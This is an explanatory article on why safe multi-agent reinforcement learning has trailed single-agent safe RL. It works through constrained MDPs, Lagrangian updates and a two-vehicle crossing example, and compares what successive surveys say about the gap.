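# Why safe multi-agent reinforcement learning has lagged behind single-agent safe reinforcement learning

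## Safe reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent may be a program that steers a robot, sets the dose of a drug or balances the load on a power grid. In safe RL, the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of damage or risk below a fixed level. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents act and learn in a shared environment, and in safe MARL the whole group must stay within such limits. The usual examples are fleets of vehicles, drone swarms and teams of warehouse robots.

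### The model for one agent

At each time step the agent finds itself in a state *s*, which describes the situation, and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*, and pays a reward r(s, a). A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Most work discounts the future: a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. The expected discounted return of a policy is then

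J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Harm enters in the same form. A cost function c(s, a) assigns a number to each harmful event, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and J_c(π) is the expected discounted total of that cost. A threshold *d* caps it. The resulting problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if it meets the limit. When there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and limit, and a feasible policy meets every limit.

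A designer could instead drop the threshold, which states the safety requirement directly, and subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. But nobody knows in advance how large the penalty should be. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that such a weighted sum needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent stays within any particular limit.

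A simple example of a CMDP is a vehicle that reaches a crossing and cannot see the other road. It enters with probability *p*, and entering earns a reward of 1. Cross traffic occupies the crossing half the time, so the chance of a collision is 0.5*p*. If the limit is 0.10, which is far too high for a real road but keeps the arithmetic simple, the best feasible policy enters with probability 0.2. This policy is random because always entering would break the limit and never entering would earn nothing. Eitan Altman's 1999 work, the foundation of the theory, established that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomise.

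### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve a CMDP puts a price on the cost and lets the learning process find the right price. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative. It turns the constrained problem into the single expression

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the term λd does not depend on the policy. Maximising L over policies is therefore an ordinary RL problem with the penalised reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm can work on it. The method alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy at the current price. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters (the weights of a neural network, say) and α for a small step size, then

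θ ← θ + α ∇[ J(π) − λ J_c(π) ],

where the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the penalised return rises fastest. The second update corrects the price, with its own step size β:

λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_c(π) − d)).

The penalty per unit of harm rises when the policy causes more harm than the threshold allows and falls when it causes less. It cannot go below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the agent for doing harm.

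At the crossing, the penalised return is p − 0.5λp, or p(1 − λ/2), so entering increases the return only while λ is below 2. Suppose λ starts at 0, β is 0.5, and in each round the vehicle adopts the policy that maximises this return for the current λ. At first it always enters, so the collision probability is 0.5, which is 0.4 above the limit, and λ rises by 0.2 a round. Once λ passes 2, the vehicle stops entering, and λ falls by 0.05 a round until it is below 2 again. From then on, each round of entering raises λ as much as four rounds of waiting lower it, so the vehicle enters 20 per cent of the time on average. This is the optimal rate under the limit, but the vehicle does not follow the policy p = 0.2 in any round.

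Practical algorithms take small steps instead of jumping between extremes, but they still oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces this to the update rule for λ, the weight on the cost. The rule adds up past violations, so λ reacts late. In the paper's experiments, cost and λ oscillated a quarter-cycle apart, and the policy exceeded the cost limit at each peak in cost. Letting λ also respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, a technique from control engineering, damped the oscillations and sharply reduced violations. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) observes a further difficulty for agents that learn a table or network of action values. If those values include the cost weighted by λ, a large change in λ forces the agent to relearn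 all of them, which is slow.

For a single agent, the Lagrangian method nonetheless has strong theoretical support. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, over a sufficiently general class of policies, the optimal value of the Lagrangian dual problem equals the best value achievable by policies that satisfy the constraints.

### What the limit covers, and when

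A limit on an expected total does little to constrain any single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with damage of exactly 5. If only the expected damage must not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is also 5, but one episode in six ends with no damage, and about one in three exceeds 5.

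Many other formulations lie between these two, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven. Some cap the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. A limit on expected cost can replace such a cap, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. But this limit can be much too strict. A policy with a 5 per cent chance of getting stuck in an unsafe state for 20 steps has an expected count of 1 unsafe step per run, even though 95 per cent of its runs have none.

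The strictest formulations require the cost to stay under its limit at every step with probability 1. A robot arm's torque limit needs this strictness because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. Penalizing violations works poorly for such limits, and engineers usually enforce them with a separate component, such as a shield that checks each action before the agent takes it.

A CMDP's limit applies to the final policy, so training can be unsafe even if the trained policy is safe. Stooke and colleagues write the stronger requirement as J_c(πₘ) ≤ d for every policy π₀, π₁, …, πₖ that the agent passes through during training. Unsafe training is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road a car could learn to avoid accidents by having them. For this reason Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected safety during learning to become paramount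 as training moved out of simulation. Kushwaha and colleagues note that most theoretical results concern the final policy, and that guarantees during learning need extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from. Constrained policy optimisation (2017), which restricts the size of each policy update, comes close to respecting the limit throughout training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the most demanding case, in which limits must hold at every step even while the agent is still learning, with planetary exploration and healthcare as the motivating uses.

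### The model for several agents

The constrained Markov game extends the CMDP to multiple agents. In each state, each of the *n* agents picks an action, and together these form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The next state depends on the joint action, and every reward and cost may depend on it too. An agent can therefore take the same action twice in the same state and get different results because the other agents acted differently.

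In most of this work each agent draws its action independently of the others once the state is given. The joint policy is then a product policy:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s).

A product policy, in which each agent randomizes independently, cannot reproduce the coordination a traffic light provides. The light can let one of two vehicles through at random and hold the other, so that each enters the intersection half the time and they never meet. If each vehicle tosses its own coin instead, each still enters half the time, but they meet in the middle a quarter of the time.

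Rewards come in two main forms. In a cooperative game, all agents share one reward, and the aim resembles that of a CMDP: find the feasible joint policy with the highest return. When each agent has its own reward, there may be no single policy that is best for everyone, so researchers look for an equilibrium instead. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a feasible set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still satisfying the constraints. Equilibrium strategies can also be more complicated than a single agent's optimal policy in a CMDP, which can usually ignore the past. Altman et al. (2008) recall that equilibrium strategies in games may have to depend on the whole history of play.

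Papers also define costs differently, which affects how hard the problem is. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023), a suite of test environments, defines each agent's cost as a function of the state and that agent's own action. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He et al., 2023) lets costs depend on the joint action. It gives the example of a road intersection, where whether a manoeuvre causes a collision depends on what the other cars do. A limit on a cost that depends on the joint action is called a joint constraint.

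In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm has information from all agents, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses this approach for teams that carry loads or control traffic signals. During training, a central critic, a network that predicts future reward or cost, receives the joint state, while each agent's policy receives only that agent's observations. The critic is not needed after training. The Lagrangian method is formally unchanged. *SafeDiSTL* uses the same two updates as above, with one team reward, one shared cost and one multiplier.

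### Two vehicles at a crossing

The rest of the subject is easier to follow with one example in hand. Take the crossing again, but let the cross traffic be a second learning vehicle. The two arrive together. The first enters with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, and they choose independently, so theirs is a product policy. Each earns 1 by entering and 0 by waiting. If both enter they collide, which leaves the rewards as they are and adds a cost of 1. The expected rewards are *p* and *q*, the expected cost is the collision probability pq, and the limit is

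pq ≤ 0.10.

| p | q | Collision probability pq | Within the limit? | Total reward p + q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | yes | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | yes | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | no | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | yes | 1.1 |

The first row is the earlier single-agent solution, with *q* fixed at 0.5. Now *q* can change too, so whether p = 0.2 is safe depends on *q*. Every pair with pq exactly 0.10 is a constrained Nash equilibrium, because neither vehicle can enter more often without breaking the limit and neither gains by entering less. Some of these equilibria are far better than others for the two vehicles together. The equal one, with *p* and *q* both about 0.32, yields a total of 0.63, while the unequal one in the last row yields 1.1. Alatur and colleagues analyse a game of the same form, in which a cost arises only if both agents choose the risky action.

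### In what sense the multi-agent field has lagged

Definitions for the multi-agent problem lagged only slightly. Altman and Shwartz (2000), in *Constrained Markov Games*, studied equilibria in such games a year after Altman's work on the single-agent theory. Learning algorithms that could find good feasible policies for several agents took longer to appear. Their guarantees also cover fewer kinds of problem or need stronger assumptions than those for a single agent. For example, the method of Alatur and colleagues provably reaches an approximate equilibrium, but only in games with finitely many states and actions and a special reward structure. Researchers have also tested multi-agent algorithms less. Four of the six environments in a table by Kushwaha and colleagues support only one agent, although their text names three more suites for teams of robots.

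The crossing example illustrates most of the reasons. The limit on *pq* depends on both vehicles, so neither can tell from its own behaviour whether it complies. While both are learning, a safe value of *p* can become unsafe when *q* rises. A penalty for collisions works well for a single agent but can lead independent vehicles to an unsafe pair of policies. Real vehicles see only part of the scene, and the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of vehicles, reaching 1,024 for ten vehicles that can each enter or wait. Ruling out every collision, rather than keeping collisions rare, requires checking what all the vehicles are about to do at once. Shared benchmarks and software also arrived later for teams than for single agents, which made it harder to find out which methods worked.

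## What surveys have said about the gap

Much of the case that safe MARL has lagged comes from survey papers. García and Fernández published a comprehensive survey of safe RL as a whole in 2015, and Wachi and colleagues cite five more from 2020 to 2023. For safe MARL, Kushwaha and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that a comprehensive survey was "still lacking". Most surveys that discuss safe MARL cover a broader subject and give it only a section or a paragraph.

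### Few methods

According to *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), three general MARL surveys describe safe MARL as a "relatively unexplored" direction. The surveys are a game-theoretic overview by Yang and Wang (2020), an overview of theories and algorithms by Zhang, Yang and Başar (2021), and a review of cooperative MARL with neural networks by Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad (2023).

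*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) discusses the gap at greater length. It covers about two decades of safe RL work, nearly all of it on single agents. Its background chapter defines the CMDP but omits the multi-agent counterpart, on the ground that "merely a few" safe MARL methods existed. The review defines that counterpart later, alongside the methods, and only for teams that share one reward.

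They discuss seven methods and find a shortcoming in each:

- Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) extends constrained policy optimisation from one agent to a team. In theory every update raises the team's reward and keeps every cost under its limit, but the updates are expensive to compute.
- MAPPO-Lagrangian is cheaper and easier to implement. It adjusts Lagrange multipliers as it learns and does not guarantee hard limits.
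- Safe Dec-PG lets agents learn without a central controller. It makes neighbouring agents share policy parameters, which can lead to worse solutions.
- CMIX handles limits on both average and peak cost. It met them in experiments, but its designers offer no theory to show that it always will.
- Robust MARL deals with uncertain rewards and transitions, under assumptions about equilibrium that may be too strong for real applications.
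- A multi-agent form of shielding blocks unsafe joint actions, provided that somebody has first written down the safety rules in a formal language.
- A safety layer that corrects the agents' actions made them much safer on some tasks, but did not remove every violation on all of them.

This list is better evidence of a gap than the phrase "merely a few" because readers can check each shortcoming against the original paper. It also shows that the small number of methods was only part of the problem in 2022. Two of the seven had a safety guarantee, but one of those needed updates that took a lot of computation, and the other needed rules written in advance.

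The same review contains a sharper contrast, which its authors do not remark on. For single agents, Gu and colleagues tabulate how much experience more than a dozen algorithms need before they come within a margin ε of the best achievable return. Their yardstick is a lower bound, an amount of data that no algorithm can beat in general. With |S| states and |A| actions, it is of the order of

|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

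so halving the margin quadruples the data. One algorithm for CMDPs, OptDual-CMDP, needs about |S| times this amount. The tables contain no multi-agent algorithm. For safe MARL, the authors name convergence and sample complexity as matters for future research.

Gu and colleagues give most of their reasons in a passage on large numbers of agents. A learning algorithm must work out how much each agent contributed to the team's costs as well as its reward, a problem known as credit assignment. One agent's actions can make another agent unsafe. The number of possible joint decisions becomes enormous as the team grows. Different agents may also face different kinds of constraint, a case that almost nobody had studied. Gu and colleagues illustrate the problem of scale with teams of a million and a billion agents. The largest team they describe in their own benchmark tasks has sixteen agents, each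 controlling part of a pair of robot arms. They look for solutions in game theory, information theory and the way geese hold a formation.

### Guarantees in theory and in practice

A year later, Garg and colleagues published a survey on teams of robots, which they describe as the first in that area to focus explicitly on safety. They define safety strictly, requiring the team to start in a safe set of states and stay inside it at all times.

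They say fewer people have worked on the multi-agent problem because finding a policy that meets the limits of a CMDP is already difficult with one agent and harder with several, though the number of attempts was rising. They focus mostly on whether theoretical guarantees hold in a working system. They sort the methods into four families and grade each one on theory and on practice.

Shields provide safety in theory and in practice, but the designer must know how the robots move and must construct a valid shield. Learned certificates provide safety only in theory. They use a neural network as a control barrier function, a function of the state that stays above zero while the system is inside a safe set. The guarantee holds only if the trained network has the required properties everywhere, which is very hard to verify. MARL that only subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour provides safety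 in neither theory nor practice. Constrained MARL, the family that includes MACPO, provides safety in theory but not in practice. Neither MARL family requires a known model of the robots or special expertise.

The guarantee proved for MACPO does not cover its working version. The proof assumes that the first joint policy is already feasible, that the algorithm knows the true value functions (the expected future reward and cost from each state), and that it solves the optimisation problem in each update exactly. The working version estimates the value functions and solves an approximate problem. The known guarantees are weaker still when agents train in a distributed way, each with a private reward. Those methods converge in the limit to a local optimum, and nothing ensures safety before then.

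This weakness is real, but it does not by itself distinguish multi-agent from single-agent RL. Garg and colleagues make the same point about constrained RL in general, and Gu and colleagues note that approximation and sampling errors can also harm the single-agent method from which MACPO is derived. Another explanation in the robotics survey is that constrained methods have more parts and are harder to implement than unconstrained ones, so practitioners tend to avoid them. The survey states explicitly that this trade-off affects both single-agent and multi-agent RL.

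Garg and colleagues come closer to identifying a difference between the two fields when they discuss verification, which means checking a trained controller before deployment. They review existing surveys of the tools for single systems before turning to teams. Exact checks on neural networks generally become intractable beyond a few hundred neurons, and in 2023 nobody had yet applied them to multi-agent systems. Teams are also harder to verify because robots may join or leave while the system is running, and messages between them may arrive late or corrupted. A proof for a fixed team with perfect communication does not cover those cases.

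The survey also includes some measured failure rates, which are scarce in this literature, from earlier studies of penalty-based collision avoidance. Those studies reported no violations with small teams, but violation rates above 3 per cent with eight agents in one study and twenty in another. The figures suggest that penalties work less well as teams grow. They cannot show how far safe MARL trails safe RL, because the studies used different tests and none of the figures is for a constrained method.

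Garg and colleagues see decomposition as a main obstacle to extending any single-agent method to a team. Decomposition means dividing a problem about the whole team into parts that individual agents can handle. A coarse division scales badly, and a fine one can make the agents needlessly cautious or miss conflicts among three or more of them. They conclude that no existing method is provably safe, scalable, computationally tractable and widely applicable at once.

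The survey that Wachi and colleagues published a year after this one, in 2024, does not discuss multi-agent safe RL. They classify more than forty pieces of research by the form of safety constraint each one uses, and their closing discussion covers the choice of formulation, the stage at which an agent must be safe, and learning from recorded data. The multi-agent case appears only in the title of a 2016 paper on autonomous driving, which they cite as an example of an application. This omission is weak evidence of neglect, because their subject is the form of the constraint and not the number of agents. But it does show that in 2024 authors could present safe RL as a field without feeling obliged to mention the multi-agent case.

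### Decentralised and competitive settings

Kushwaha and colleagues give safe MARL considerable space and name it in their survey's title alongside single-agent safety. They describe single-agent safe RL as "relatively well-studied" but say safe MARL "remains a young research area". They attribute the lack of surveys on safe MARL to the field's newness.

According to the later survey, most existing work on safe MARL concerns cooperative teams. The survey attributes this to the state of MARL in general, which is most tractable when all agents share a goal or when two players have exactly opposite goals. For cooperative teams, it cites MACPO and sketches the proof that each update improves the reward while respecting the limits. It does not repeat the warning by Garg and colleagues that the working algorithm departs from the assumptions of the proof, so a reader who relied on this survey alone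 would get a more optimistic view of the cooperative case.

There are fewer methods outside that case. The survey's main example of decentralised learning is a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, in which each agent takes account only of those within a fixed number of links in a communication network. The agents update their policies one after another, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the system still improves its reward and satisfies its constraints. Kushwaha and colleagues call this one of few attempts at decentralised safe MARL. They find even less work on agents with conflicting interests. They write that algorithms that compute a constrained Nash equilibrium are "not well-developed", and their example is a 2025 method by Zheng and Gu for driving, in which one vehicle plans as the leader and anticipates how the other will respond.

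The survey ends with five open problems, three of which concern multi-agent settings. It attributes this split to how new multi-agent safety is. Those three problems contain most of the survey's explanation for the gap.

The decentralised problem is to keep a whole system safe when each agent sees only its surroundings and there is no central authority. If drones in a swarm must stay a certain distance apart, no single drone can check that every pair does. With limited communication, a drone may learn of another's movement too late to react. The survey suggests borrowing from control theory, where separate controllers already cooperate to keep a power grid within its voltage limits.

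In the competitive problem, the agents belong to different owners, as with cars from different manufacturers or companies that trade shares, and each has its own goal and safety limits. Constrained policy optimisation does not carry over directly, because an update that benefits one agent may harm another. An agent may also have to give up a great deal of reward to protect itself when others behave recklessly. Some researchers have written rules by hand for self-interested cars in traffic, but learning such behaviour remains a largely open problem.

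The last of the three is adaptation. A fleet may meet new kinds of vehicle, a factory may add or remove robots, and traffic rules may change. A policy that was safe after training can then become unsafe, and the agents have to detect and correct this without causing an accident. When several agents adapt at once, each changes the conditions the others face. Kushwaha and colleagues write that safe RL under changing conditions has received little study of any kind.

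The remaining two problems concern single agents, so single-agent safe reinforcement learning is unfinished too. One is to avoid every violation throughout training, and the other is to stay safe when the agent cannot observe the full state. The authors expect progress on the first to help with adaptation in teams. If they are right, multi-agent research lags partly because some of its results depend on single-agent results that do not yet exist.

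### The surveys compared

| Survey | Year | On safety with several agents | Reasons offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang; Zhang, Yang and Başar; Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad | 2020–2023 | "Relatively unexplored", in the summary by Garg and colleagues | The summary mentions none |
| Gu and colleagues | 2022 | "Merely a few" methods | Credit assignment for costs; agents that destabilise one another; very large teams; differing constraints |
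| Garg and colleagues | 2023 | Relatively few works, though more each year; guarantees for constrained MARL fail in practice | CMDPs are hard even for one agent; proofs rest on unrealistic assumptions; team problems are hard to divide; communication is unreliable |
| Wachi and colleagues | 2024 | Nothing | None |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | 2026 | A "young" area; no general solutions for decentralised or competitive settings | No agent can check a global limit alone; agents have conflicting goals; teams and conditions change |

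### What the judgements rest on

None of these surveys measures the gap. They do not count papers by year or describe a systematic search that others could repeat. Their tables of methods and software list selected examples, so the proportions in them partly reflect that selection.

A raw count of papers would not show whether safe MARL is neglected either. If one RL paper in ten concerned several agents, and researchers in both groups cared equally about safety, there would still be nine single-agent safety papers for every multi-agent one. To show that safe MARL receives too little attention, a survey would have to compare the share of MARL papers that deal with safety to the share of single-agent papers that do, and none of these surveys makes that comparison.

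The nearest thing to such a comparison is a remark by Garg and colleagues that, of the seven surveys of multi-agent RL they cite, only one, by Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), also covers safety. The only other work they name as covering both subjects is the review by Gu and colleagues. One in seven is a low share, but it reflects only the surveys they happened to cite.

Gu and colleagues call safe MARL a "relatively new area that has emerged in recent years". Earlier in the same review, they use the same words for single-agent safe RL with neural networks, and in the abstract they describe the study of safe RL algorithms as a whole as being in its early stages. Their use of "new" therefore does not distinguish the two fields. In 2026, "young" describes the learning algorithms much better than the problem, which Altman and Shwartz studied in 2000.

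The judgements also draw on overlapping sources. Garg and colleagues cite four surveys when they call safe MARL relatively unexplored: the three general ones and the review by Gu and colleagues. Yaodong Yang and Jun Wang, who wrote one of the general surveys, also co-wrote that review. Kushwaha and colleagues support the word "young" by citing two papers that propose methods, one on multi-agent shielding and one that introduced MACPO. Researchers proposing a new method have an obvious reason to describe their area as unexplored. Shangding Gu is the first author of both the MACPO paper and the 2022 review, which describes MACPO as the first safe MARL algorithm that learns without a model of its environment. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a general MARL review, lists both works in its bibliography. A small group of researchers thus supplied an early method, several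 of the test environments and a much-cited assessment of the field.

The assessment may still be right despite the shared authorship. Garg and colleagues examined the methods and found faults that the inventors' review had not stressed, such as the assumptions behind MACPO. Their findings independently support the claim that guarantees are weak, but not the claim that the area is neglected.

The most recent survey, by Kushwaha and colleagues, does not cite the robotics survey by Garg and colleagues, which has a full section on safe MARL. Their statement that no comprehensive survey exists can still stand, because the earlier one covers only robots and physical safety. They also omit the equilibrium-finding method of Alatur and colleagues. They describe the 2022 review by Gu and colleagues as forthcoming in a journal, although their own bibliography dates its publication to December 2024,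 so parts of the text are evidently older than the April 2026 revision. Where they report that few methods exist for some setting, the true number may therefore be somewhat higher.

### How the complaint has changed

The surveys' complaint narrowed between 2022 and 2026. Gu and colleagues had few methods of any kind to report. The later robotics survey had enough methods to sort into families, and it examined which guarantees could be trusted. Kushwaha and colleagues, the most recent of the three, consider the algorithms for cooperative teams with central training workable and see the main deficiency in decentralised and competitive settings.

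The change from "no methods" to "no decentralised or competitive methods" is mainly a more exact statement of which settings lack a general solution. The 2022 list already included Safe Dec-PG, which needed no central controller. Gu and colleagues had also raised competitive and mixed games, and asked how an agent could act safely when it knows little about its opponent. Some of the change also comes from the authors' interests, since the surveys differ in scope. The later complaint is more useful because a single new algorithm could prove it wrong, whereas "relatively unexplored" could remain true for decades.

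The reasons surveys give for the gap have changed less than their complaints about it, and many of those reasons explain less than they seem to. Credit assignment, instability and the number of joint actions are problems for all of MARL, with or without safety limits, and they did not prevent its best-known successes. Garg and colleagues themselves point out that many of RL's biggest achievements have been in multiplayer games such as Go, poker and StarCraft. However, a game-playing program can tolerate some instability if it wins often enough, while a team under a safety limit may not be able to tolerate any. These difficulties could therefore hinder safe MARL more than MARL in general, but none of the surveys tests whether they do.

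The difficulty of solving a CMDP, for its part, affects single agents too. That leaves a smaller set of reasons that arise only when safety and several agents come together. Kushwaha and colleagues identify the most basic of them in a passage on dividing a global cost among the agents. If the cost is a sum of separate terms,

c(s, a) = c₁(s, a₁) + c₂(s, a₂) + … + cₙ(s, aₙ),

each agent can limit its own term. Many safety requirements, including the avoidance of collisions, do not split up in this way, and the authors describe the design of local costs that provably protect the whole team as a hard problem that remains unsolved.

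## Safety constraints that depend on several agents at once

The crossing shows why local costs that protect a whole team are so hard to design. The two vehicles enter with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their collision probability pq must not exceed 0.10. The first vehicle therefore complies as long as

p ≤ 0.10 / q.

Since *q* can be as high as 1, no value of *p* above 0.10 is safe regardless of what the other vehicle does.

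### Dividing the limit in advance

A designer could remove this dependence by giving each vehicle a fixed cap, p ≤ a and q ≤ b, so that neither needs to know what the other is doing. Both vehicles may reach their caps at once, so the caps are safe only if ab ≤ 0.10. Equal caps let each vehicle enter with probability at most √0.10, or about 0.316. But these caps forbid the pair (0.5, 0.2), even though its collision probability is exactly 0.10, which is within the limit. Caps of 0.5 and 0.2 would allow that pair but forbid (0.3, 0.3), which is safer, with a collision probability of 0.09.

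Every choice of caps has this drawback. On a unit square with *p* and *q* as the axes, the feasible pairs cover an area of 0.10 + 0.10 ln 10, or about 0.33, while the pairs allowed by safe caps form a rectangle with an area of at most 0.10. Fixed caps therefore admit no more than about 30 per cent of the feasible policies. They don't necessarily reduce the reward, since caps of 1 and 0.1 admit the best pair, with a total reward of 1.1. But to know which caps to choose, a designer would first have to solve the joint problem.

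Equal treatment also sacrifices more reward as the team grows. Suppose ten vehicles meet, and the chance that two or more enter together must stay below 0.10. If all ten behave alike, each can enter about 5.4 per cent of the time, for a total reward of 0.54. If one vehicle always enters and each of the others enters 1.1 per cent of the time, the team stays within the same limit and its total reward is 1.10.

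The feasible set is also not convex, so a point halfway between two feasible points may be infeasible. The pairs (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1) both meet the limit exactly. Halfway between them, *p* and *q* are both 0.55, and the collision probability is 0.3025, about three times the limit. An algorithm that averages two safe joint policies, or moves in a straight line from one to the other, can produce unsafe ones.

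With a shared signal such as a traffic light, the vehicles could switch at random between the two pairs, and the collision probability would stay at 0.10. A single agent that controlled both vehicles could do this, and for such an agent the problem has a convenient form. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, point out that a CMDP is not convex in the policy either, but becomes a linear program when written in terms of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Independent agents lose this advantage because their joint behaviour must also be a product of separate policies. At the crossing, the product requirement reads

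P(both enter) × P(both wait) = P(only first enters) × P(only second enters),

which is not a linear condition.

### Costs that add up and costs that do not

Some team limits are much easier to divide among agents. Suppose each entry burns one unit of fuel and the expected total must satisfy *p* + *q* ≤ 0.6. The feasible set is now convex, and the vehicles can trade shares at a fixed rate, with one gaining 0.1 whenever the other gives up 0.1. Under the collision limit, the rate depends on the starting values of *p* and *q*. Lowering *p* from 1 to 0.9 lets *q* rise from 0.10 to only 0.11, while lowering *p* from 0.2 to 0.1 lets *q* rise from 0.5 to 1.

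Alatur and colleagues give the additive case as an example where a team can easily find a safe policy. Each agent has its own state, its actions affect only that state, and the cost is a sum with one term per agent, so each agent can minimise its own term without consulting the others. The separate states matter as much as the sum, because if one robot can push another into a hazard, the second robot no longer controls its own term, even if the costs still add up.

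A collision cost cannot take this form. Suppose it were a sum c₁ + c₂, where each term depended only on one vehicle's action. The cost is 0 when only the first enters, when only the second enters and when both wait:

c₁(enter) + c₂(wait) = 0
c₁(wait) + c₂(enter) = 0
c₁(wait) + c₂(wait) = 0

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives c₁(enter) + c₂(enter) = 0. But the cost when both enter is 1.

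The best-known formulation of safe MARL, introduced with MACPO in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), defines each agent's costs as functions of the state and that agent's own action. Gu, Kuba and colleagues warn that agents can cause hazards together even when each is safe on its own, such as when two cars cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. They justify using individual costs by arguing that an action has only a local effect at first and harms other agents later. For example, a car that runs a red light may hit nobody, but the disturbed traffic can become dangerous soon afterwards.

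The formulation represents this delayed harm through the state. If both vehicles enter, the next state can record a crash, and each vehicle can then incur a cost for being in that state. The formulation can therefore represent collisions, but only one step late and only if the state records them. It leaves out harm that a joint action causes immediately. This omission simplifies MACPO's updates, because each agent can estimate the change in its own cost from its own new policy, provided that all the agents change their policies only slightly.

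Ji and colleagues adopted the algorithm's definition for the Safety-Gymnasium test suite, and by 2025 it was the usual one. Feng, Dorothy and Fu report in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* that most work on constrained Markov games uses individual costs, and little of it considers a cost that depends on every agent's actions.

### Assigning blame for a shared violation

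When two vehicles collide at a crossing, either could have prevented the collision by waiting. If each is therefore assigned full responsibility, one collision is counted twice. Assigning half to each corrects the total but understates what either vehicle could have prevented. A learning algorithm needs some rule for assigning responsibility, because each agent can change only its own policy.

The simplest rule assigns the team's full cost to every agent, as Jordan and colleagues do. After each episode, an agent multiplies the team's total cost by a term measuring how a change in its policy would have altered the probability of its actions. Other vehicles' collisions still enter the gradient estimate of a vehicle that waited throughout. Such errors average out over many episodes, but they make learning noisier, and a larger team adds more of them.

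This rule also requires every agent to judge whether the current joint policy meets the limit. Agents can do this when they all observe the same cost. If their costs differ, the method no longer applies directly, and Jordan and colleagues leave that case open. If only the thresholds differ, the agents can adopt the strictest one, as long as they can tell each other their thresholds.

Another rule charges an agent the average cost of its action, given how the others currently behave. Alatur and colleagues calculate this as

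c̃ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ c(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents, π₋ᵢ for their policies, and the sum runs over everything they might do. At the crossing, each entry costs the first vehicle *q* and the second vehicle *p*. This is exactly the harm that one vehicle can avoid by waiting, but it can look unfair. At the pair (1, 0.1), the vehicle that always enters pays 0.1 per entry, while the one that rarely enters pays 1. The cautious vehicle has to adapt to the reckless one.

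Another idea, from research on shared rewards, is to estimate an agent's contribution by asking what would have happened if it had acted differently. Gu, Kuba and colleagues mention one such method, which relies on a critic with access to the joint action. They wrote in 2021 that it was still unclear how to build safety constraints into such methods.

### Equilibria under shared limits

When agents have different goals, the question is which joint policies are stable. In an ordinary game, a player may choose any of its strategies whatever the others do, but in a generalised Nash problem, the others' choices determine which strategies it may use, just as *q* determines the largest permitted *p*. At a generalised Nash equilibrium, every player does as well as it can among the strategies that the others' choices allow.

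A constrained Nash equilibrium applies this idea to policies in a Markov game. The joint policy π* must be feasible, and for every agent *i*

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(π*) for every πᵢ that keeps the joint policy feasible.

Here Jᵢ is agent *i*'s own expected return.

Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that an equilibrium exists in which each player's policy depends only on the current state. According to Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, this result requires the game to have finitely many states and actions and to satisfy a strong Slater condition. If the players care about long-run average costs instead of discounted ones, the game must also be irreducible, which roughly means that play can get from any state to any other.

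A Slater condition requires slack in the constraints. In the version in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023), whatever strategies the other players use, each player must have a strategy that keeps it strictly within its own limits. The two-vehicle crossing satisfies this condition because a vehicle that waits has no collisions.

With three vehicles, the answer depends on how the designer assigns the costs. If each vehicle's limit covers only its own collisions, a vehicle can still meet its limit by waiting. If all three share a limit on the total number of collisions, the condition fails because the second and third vehicles may both enter every time, and the first cannot prevent it. Individual costs are less informative about the team's safety, but they make it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists.

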